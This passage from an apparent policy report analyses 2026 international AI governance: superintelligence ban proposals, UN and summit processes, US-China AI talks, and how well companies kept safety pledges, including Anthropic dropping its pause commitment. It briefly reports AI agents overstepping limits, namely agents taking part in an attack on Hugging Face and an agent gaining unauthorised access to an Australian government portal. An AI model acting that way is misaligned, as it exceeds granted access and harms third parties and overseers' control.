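The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, published in October 2025. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They use the word for systems that outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and under that definition the ban would cover all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters.

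*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) includes a similar condition. The organisations that endorsed it include Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO. This coalition is unusually broad for American politics, but it is weaker evidence of what scientists think or what people in Lagos or Jakarta want.

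Neither group of signatories named anyone to judge whether consensus exists. The UN Panel is an obvious candidate, since it already has a mandate from the General Assembly. But one of its 40 members could hold up the technology for the whole world if the Panel had to be unanimous, and 14 could if it needed a two-thirds majority. Governments that now take a moderate interest in who sits on the Panel would fight over its seats, and members would find it harder to change their minds in public. A survey of researchers would spread the power more widely, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. AI company staff would be a difficult case, because they know the systems best but often have a financial stake in the outcome.

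Public support is also hard to measure. Alongside the Statement, the institute published a poll of about 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent of whom thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. A vote in Congress would bind the companies that matter most today, but nearly everyone affected would have no say in it, and no institution could ask the rest of the world what it wants.

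In practice, the United States and China would hold the veto, because most frontier developers work in one of those countries and a government that rejected the judge's ruling could let them continue. The institute's president seems to recognise this problem. His response to the September speeches at the UN, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), asks every country to require licences for AI systems. Companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it and again before they release it, and countries would exclude companies that couldn't comply from their markets. A national agency would make the decision without having to wait for the world's scientists to agree.

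Regulators already treat medicines this way. A drug company has to give an agency evidence that its product is safe, and the agency decides even if some doctors remain unconvinced. This burden of proof is the useful part of the Statement, and a government could adopt it without defining consensus. The analogy is limited because a company can try a drug on a few volunteers first, while the signatories fear that after the first real test of a superintelligent system there might be no chance to run another.

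For now, the test would be easy to apply. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the head of a leading company's AI work finds that hard to imagine, there is no consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. The test would be harder to apply later, when half the experts are satisfied and half are not.

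### How scientists reach agreement

The UN Panel is somewhat independent of governments. António Guterres picked its members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality, and the current members include two Americans and two Chinese. They review existing research and report findings that are relevant to policy, but they don't recommend policies. Their mandate excludes military AI.

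Governments don't edit the AI Panel's findings, whereas government delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its main summary line by line. That process is slow and tends to soften the wording, but a minister will find it harder to disown a sentence that their own delegate approved. The AI Panel can write more quickly and bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore what it writes.

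In its preliminary report of 1 July, the Panel concluded that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. It estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. It also found that safety tools often rely on limited testing data from the companies themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The members were unsure whether productivity gains would lead to broader growth or what would happen to jobs, and they thought shortages of energy and good data might slow the technology.

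The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Over 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. TIME reported that the US government declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had supported the previous one.

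In the 2025 edition, the writers described experts as divided over loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In 2026, the writers judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The Hugging Face attack came five months later. Because the technology changes so fast, a yearly report can be out of date before governments have discussed it.

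The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is narrower and deals only with research priorities. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including staff of American companies and Chinese universities, agreed on a list of them. The list covers assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. The participants looked for topics on which competitors gain by cooperating, as rival aircraft makers do when they share information about crashes. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can support such a list, so readers can infer little from it about how worried the participants were.

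The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings that have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023, among them Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to make developers demonstrate safety before deployment, and to agree on red lines that others can verify. The participants had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks, so their agreement doesn't show whether AI researchers in general would support these policy recommendations.

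All four bodies agree that capabilities are growing quickly, that current tests are unreliable, and that nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of much more capable systems. However, their conclusions are not independent, because some of the same people are involved in several of them. Bengio co-chairs the Panel, chairs the Safety Report, helped to write the Singapore Consensus and takes part in the Dialogues, and several other scientists appear in more than one. The overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, but a sceptical government could reasonably ask for reviewers from outside this group.

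Scientists still disagree, mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. A government needs answers to those questions to decide how much growth to give up for safety.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits outside the UN. Participants endorsed a non-binding text at each one.

| Summit | Main commitments | Who endorsed the text | Who declined |
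|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Recognise that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm; study the risks together | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No major participant |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers: work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China, which took part |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable; widen access | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | The US and the UK |
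| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread AI's benefits; support secure and trustworthy AI by voluntary means | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | No major participant |

The number of endorsements roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the commitments on severe risks became weaker. Seoul came closest to a rule, since a shared threshold would have let governments determine when a model was too dangerous, but China did not sign. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the 2025 Paris text, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government declined partly because it found too little in the text on national security, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

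The New Delhi summit brought all the countries back into agreement on a declaration that required little of them. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

### The UN, the G7 and the G20

The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state, including the many outside the G7 and G20. It met in Geneva in July 2026, days after the Panel's preliminary report, and will meet in New York in 2027. Companies, researchers and campaigners can also take part. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but participants don't negotiate rules, and military uses are excluded here too. A small state can put its concerns on record there but can't make anyone act on them.

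The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto. Aguirre recounted that in September the Council heard Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, call for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council would struggle to make such measures binding while the United States opposes global governance.

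In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD later gave companies a common form for reporting how they follow it. Seven governments with similar legal systems can settle details faster than the 193 members of the United Nations. But China is not in the G7, so it has no reason to treat the code as its own.

The G20 looks better suited to the task, because the United States, China, India and the EU all belong to it. But the United States chairs the group in 2026, which gives it great influence over the agenda. The American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, when Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year, Sky News Arabia reported.

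### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

US and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The current talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the two sides' first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the exchange.

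Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments then published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both texts. In the American text, the countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The wording is otherwise almost the same. Officials will exchange views on risks and benefits, and the governments will set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The Americans scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used the Chinese version of the name and date.

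The White House announced that the two sides had also agreed to call the technology super intelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese officials kept calling it AI. Their spokesperson referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Beijing Review, 2026), and Xi used the ordinary term in Shenzhen in November. If the two governments give different accounts of something as simple and minor as a name, an American report of what Xi accepted on military AI deserves some caution, especially as VOA noted that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included that understanding.

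Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Stan reported that the original American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security, which might leave out an attack on a private company. Even with a clear definition, a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government could not have warned China during the attack, even with a perfect telephone line. The channel would work much better if developers had to inform their own governments quickly.

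Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline depends on someone answering it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In September the leaders also discussed a plan to strengthen crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That plan may therefore matter as much as the AI channel.

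### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

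Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

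The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides then confirmed a separate round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. There appears to be no public confirmation that this round took place, or account of what it produced. The known results from November are therefore the military understanding that Bessent described and a general promise to cooperate.

Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, had suggested the more specific subject of what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the first item on Bessent's list, so it might be a realistic place to start. For example, officials could compare how each country tests whether models help with biological weapons, without revealing how to build a better model.

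Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their leaders, which a committee of scientists could not do. But they also bargain over tariffs, minerals and chips, and either government could suspend the AI talks to gain something in those negotiations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### The American case: keep the lead

Trump says that the United States is ahead, that AI is "almost completely good", and that America would be foolish to give up its advantage. After the September summit, he put the lead at a year or more and told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He was also unwilling to open American work to China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

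There is also a safety argument for this. If someone is going to build extremely powerful AI, American officials would rather it were companies they can question and, if necessary, restrain. According to Udinmwen, Bessent argues that American laboratories need their lead to counter dangerous Chinese applications. A treaty that slowed the United States while China quietly continued would leave Americans less safe and less influential.

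Kratsios also objects to international institutions themselves. He supports talks with China but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejects "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. American voters can vote out a president who regulates AI badly, but they can't vote out a UN official. A global regulator might also be slow to correct mistakes, because many governments would have to agree.

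This case is much stronger for foreign threats than for American accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and being a year ahead of China did nothing to contain them. A large lead could even let Washington slow down for a few months and still stay ahead. Trump hasn't accepted that reasoning, but he has agreed to an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, which suggests that he sees some shared danger.

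### The Chinese case: the UN, and no slowdown

China's leaders want AI rules set by institutions in which every state has a voice. At a Pacific summit in 2025, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In a recent joint statement, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supported multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN, El Balad reported.

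American calls for a slowdown look self-serving from Beijing. Amodei asked the industry to pace itself and, in the same essay, warned that China should be prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. The US government also restricts the chips that Chinese developers can use. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should agree to stop while it is behind. ChinaTechNews reported that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering that would help the United States.

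China has its own interests in working through the UN, where it can count on more support than in the G7. A headquarters in Shanghai would also give it influence over the new body's staff and agenda. But its support for multilateral rules may not extend to those that would limit its own military. It abstained on the 2025 resolution about nuclear command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

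Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, so each government suspected that the proposed slowdown would benefit the other. They can't both be right if everyone complies. But each has reason to fear being the only one to comply, and neither could detect the other's cheating with much confidence. Their disagreement is partly about facts that better monitoring could establish.

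### The case for common rules

For the EU and the other signatories of the Call for Control, the main argument is that they bear risks from systems they don't supervise. ChinaTechNews reported that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal in Australia, which later signed the Call. Australians had no part in training the agent and no vote on the officials who might have regulated OpenAI.

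Common standards would also save work. If evaluators in Canada, Kenya and Singapore used the same tests and trusted one another's results, each country wouldn't have to examine every model itself, and developers could prepare one set of evidence instead of thirty. Agreeing to testing, incident reports and independent evaluation would also be a much smaller concession for the United States than agreeing to stop development. The European Union already requires some of these measures by law for models on its market, so its members can argue that regulation and access to frontier AI are compatible.

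Critics reply that these governments want to write rules for other countries' companies. According to El Balad, John Gong, an economist in Beijing, said Europe lacks the capital, energy and skilled staff to be a main developer of advanced AI and doesn't want to be left out of talks about governing it. The critics are probably partly right, since a country with no frontier laboratory loses little by asking for stricter tests. But countries routinely regulate imported cars and medicines they could not make themselves, and the people who use those products are entitled to protection.

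This group's harder problem is that few of the developers it wants to regulate are based in its member countries, and those countries' market rules barely cover models that companies use only internally. The members need either the US government's cooperation or enough combined buying power to persuade companies to accept their terms voluntarily.

### The case for access first

Many poorer countries worry first about a different risk, that AI will make other countries richer and leave them dependent. India put this concern at the centre of the New Delhi summit. A district hospital without a radiologist may gain more from an imperfect diagnostic model than it loses from the model's errors. If frontier companies slow down for five years, patients at that hospital may still be waiting for their first AI tool while people in rich countries keep using the ones they already have.

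Governments that hold this view also worry about who writes the safety rules. An expensive testing requirement might protect users, but it could also keep Indian or Nigerian developers out of the market and favor the few companies that can afford the tests. These governments would rather see money for computing power, electricity, training and data in local languages. China understood the appeal of this early. Its 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity had more than 140 co-sponsors and passed without a vote.

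Access and safety conflict less often than speakers have suggested. According to The Straits Times, the UN Panel found that many countries can't assess advanced AI and depend on technologies they can't fully understand or control. An engineer in Nairobi who learns to adapt a model for local use gains much of what she needs to test it. Kenya and South Africa both signed the Call for Control, so their leaders evidently don't think they have to choose between access and safety.

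The conflict is mainly over money and timing. If rich states ask for safety commitments now and offer help later, poorer ones may suspect that the help won't come. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and many of them have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. A similar bargain on AI would be more credible if the funding came with the first commitments, but Guterres's proposed fund still has no named donors.

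## Have earlier commitments been kept?

AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have scored how well they kept several sets of them. This record can help a government decide how far to rely on the promises of autumn 2026. Companies have mostly kept the promises that cost little or helped them sell. They have done worse on the expensive ones, and in one important case the company rewrote its promise before it had to act on it.

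### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images.

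Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts its model weights to the staff who need access. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

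The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 per cent. That figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged about 84 per cent, still the best result. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. This gap is serious because a thief who gets the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

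A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Companies have a good reason to publish little about how they protect model weights, because the details might help someone steal the weights. That reason doesn't apply to rewards for reporting flaws, which work only if people know about them. Yet the average score on that commitment was 34 per cent and half the companies scored zero, so at least some of the low scores probably reflect real neglect. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them.

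The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything, because a company that would have marked its images anyway got the same credit as one that started because of the White House commitments. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

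The text had two large gaps. In the July version, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so they didn't cover new models weaker than GPT-4. No one was responsible for monitoring compliance, either. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence needed to show it has been met, suit the type of company signing, and require a public report, perhaps after six months. The White House Accord of 2026 adds an outside auditor but still sets no date for a first report.

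### What the companies promised at Seoul

Naming an outside evaluator in a commitment doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will get access to the models. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given it pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

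A month later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They included most of the large American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* has the list). The companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks (Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*). Others joined later, and the British government added them to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on 7 February 2025.

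Roughly ten of the original 16 had published a framework by the time the Paris summit opened. That count includes xAI, which had only a draft and said it would finish it within three months, but took until August. Progress since then has been slow. In March 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted Anthropic and 11 other companies with frameworks of this kind. Even if all 12 were original signatories, four of the 16 would still have had none a year after the deadline.

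Stopping when the risks are too high is also a harder promise to keep than publishing a framework, and the Seoul text leaves each company to decide what counts as too high. Most of the frameworks describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards that should follow. They generally don't set a probability of disaster that the company would refuse to accept, name an outside body to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or specify how long a pause would last. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic was the only frontier company to explain in a structured way why it went ahead with its models. Without such an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company judged the risks acceptable or never seriously considered the question.

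### Was Google late?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google had said in the spring that it considered the March release experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It replied to the letter that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models go through rigorous checks by the UK institute and other outside testers.

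The critics have the better argument about safety, because members of the public could use the model and calling it "experimental" did not reduce the harm it could do. But the wording of the commitments favors Google. The Seoul signatories promised to be transparent without saying how soon after a release, and Google's 2023 promise to the White House, to publish a report on every significant new public release, had no deadline either. A clause requiring the model card on the first day that anyone outside the company could use the model would have prevented the dispute or settled it quickly.

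### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Once a model reached a capability threshold, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, which includes filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection for the weights. That same month it narrowed the standard, ruling that its defences need not cover sophisticated insiders. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short in the first year, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the extra days had produced better tests. That may well be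 true, but the company still responded to a small breach by relaxing the rule.

In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped its pledge to pause. The old conditions are in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The new conditions are in version 3.0 (2026).

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
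|---|---|---|
| A model needs safeguards that Anthropic can't provide | Use equivalent interim measures. If those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Keep at least the existing ASL-3 protections and publish a report on the risks. No general duty to delay |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | As above | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
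| Every close rival can show strong safety | As above | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, under an escape clause in a footnote | No commitment to delay |

Version 3.0 defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed this threshold.

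The last row of the table matters most because several companies are close to one another at the frontier and their safeguards vary. In that situation, neither of the new duties to delay applies. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* softens this a little by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic did halt some work that summer, even though its pledge had ended, but outsiders can't enforce a commitment to strongly consider pausing.

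### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old policy. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove them dangerous. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition than in safety. Third, no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

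These reflect the familiar worry that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. In version 3.0, Anthropic adds that such a company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Critics were angry partly about the change itself and partly because people had believed the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he conceded that people could easily get the impression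 that the company was binding itself. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post wrote that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to support it, with reservations. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models add little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge openly and explain why, which they prefer. They also value the new risk reports, which can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks. Chris Painter of METR also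 welcomed the reports, but he warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a clear threshold gets used to more and more risk (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

Anthropic didn't breach the old policy, because it had reserved the right to make changes and published the new policy by its effective date. For anyone relying on the pledge, though, the result is much the same as a breach. The company also acknowledges in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge before it had ever required a long pause.

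The argument about competitors is strong against a pause that lasts a year or has no end date, but much weaker against a short one. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work for weeks in 2026 and stayed among the leaders, which suggests that Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for, say, two months while it told governments what it had found. Williams and Freund similarly complain that the company could have added more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

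The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't mitigate. The company could answer that the Seoul text let it choose its own limit, but if so, the promise never ruled out very much.

### Grades from a campaign group

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. AI experts grade each company on the scale American universities use, and the institute also surveys the companies.

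| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

No company scored higher than a D+ for existential safety in the index that Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios concluded from the index that the largest developers had weakened key commitments and that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

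Judging by the safety framework grades, signing the Seoul commitments did little by itself. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) both signed, and two years later the experts gave them an F and a D-. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not among the first 16 signatories, got the same grades.

The obvious objection to these grades is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in early 2026 and published the Statement on Superintelligence, and bad grades support the argument that voluntary promises have failed. Experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the six areas they assess. One is existential safety, which someone sceptical about extinction risk would be unlikely to choose.

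One way to test the index for bias is to compare it with the work of Wang and colleagues, who were at universities and used different questions. Four companies appear in both, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank above Meta each time. Only the top two change places. The ranking therefore looks fairly reliable, though both methods reward companies that publish a lot. How well the companies perform is much less certain. Anthropic got a C+ in the index and 80 per cent from Wang and colleagues, which would give a reader quite different impressions of the company. The results differ because Wang and colleagues asked whether Anthropic had done what it promised, while the institute's experts asked whether its practices are good enough. Small changes in the grades also mean little. OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C since the winter edition, but its score is only two hundredths of a point below the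 boundary.

### The Hiroshima reports

The companies can also report on how they themselves apply the G7 code of conduct. The OECD launched a framework for this, named after the G7's Hiroshima process, in February 2025. Companies answer the same seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

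This is close to the public report that Wang and colleagues ask for, although it arrived 16 months after the promise instead of six. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question, and a vague answer is at least on record. But the OECD does not audit the answers, so readers still have to find out whether they are true, and the companies with the least to show can decline to take part.

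### What goes with keeping a promise?

None of the promises so far was legally binding. They differed in how precise they were, whether they had a deadline, and whether they named an outside party to check compliance.

| Promise | Precise? | Deadline | Outside checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images (White House) | Fairly | None | None | About 84% among companies that make such models |
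| Protect model weights (White House) | Fairly | None | None | 17% |
| Reward reports of flaws (White House) | Yes | None | None | 34% |
| Give access before release (Bletchley) | Partly | None | UK institute | Three of four developers had not done so after five months |
| Publish a framework (Seoul) | Fairly | February 2025 | None | Roughly ten of 16 on time, one of them with a draft |
| Stop if risks are too high (Seoul) | No | None | None | Outsiders can't tell |
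| Evaluate models every three months (Anthropic) | Yes | Every three months | None | Three days late, then relaxed |
| Pause without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | Partly | When a model crosses a threshold | None | Dropped |

The evidence is strongest for the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the eight days before the Paris summit opened, which is hard to explain unless the date mattered. But this is one deadline, for a document that a small team can write in a few months. It provides little evidence about whether a deadline would make a company assign a tenth of its staff to security.

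Precise wording makes a breach easy to see. Anthropic's three-day delay was detectable only because it had set a deadline of three months, whereas nobody can show that a company has failed to "empower" its safety team. But companies don't necessarily keep precise promises more often. The bounty commitment was about as clear as any in the White House text, and half the signatories showed no evidence of keeping it. A company may even drop its precise promises first, because a visible breach would embarrass it.

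Bletchley is the only case with an outside checker, and that checker had to wait for an invitation. The effect of legal force is even harder to judge, because the Californian and European rules for frontier developers became enforceable only in 2026.

How hard a promise is to keep explains the results in the table at least as well as any of these features. Marking images is cheap, and the large companies had already agreed on a technical standard for it. Securing model weights against a foreign intelligence service is very expensive, and a company that paused could lose its place at the frontier. The easier promises also tend to be easier to word precisely and to set a date for, so eight rows are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the difficulty. The rows aren't independent either, because the same few companies appear in most of them and wrote or negotiated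 much of the language themselves.

California's law requires developers above a certain size to publish the kind of framework that the Seoul signatories promised voluntarily. This allows a better test of whether a legal duty makes companies more likely to publish. If companies that published late or not at all after Seoul publish on time under the law, the main difference will be the legal duty, since the companies and the task will be the same.

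## How could anyone check that a commitment is kept?

An official can check whether a developer has published the framework that California requires by looking at the company's website. Most of the promises of autumn 2026 are harder to check because they concern what happens inside buildings and computers that outsiders can't access.

| Promise | Observable sign | Who could see it | What would stay hidden |
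|---|---|---|---|
| Train no model with more than a set amount of computation | Large buildings, heavy electricity use, purchases of chips, logs on the chips | Satellite analysts, power companies, chip makers, inspectors | What the chips computed, and any chips that nobody has declared |
| Test every model before release | A dated report, and logs of the tests | Anyone can read a published report; evaluators with access can read the logs | Models that stay inside the company, and tests that it ran but left out |
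| Report serious incidents | A report filed on time, or a complaint from a victim | Regulators, victims, other companies | Incidents that harmed no outsider or that the company itself missed |
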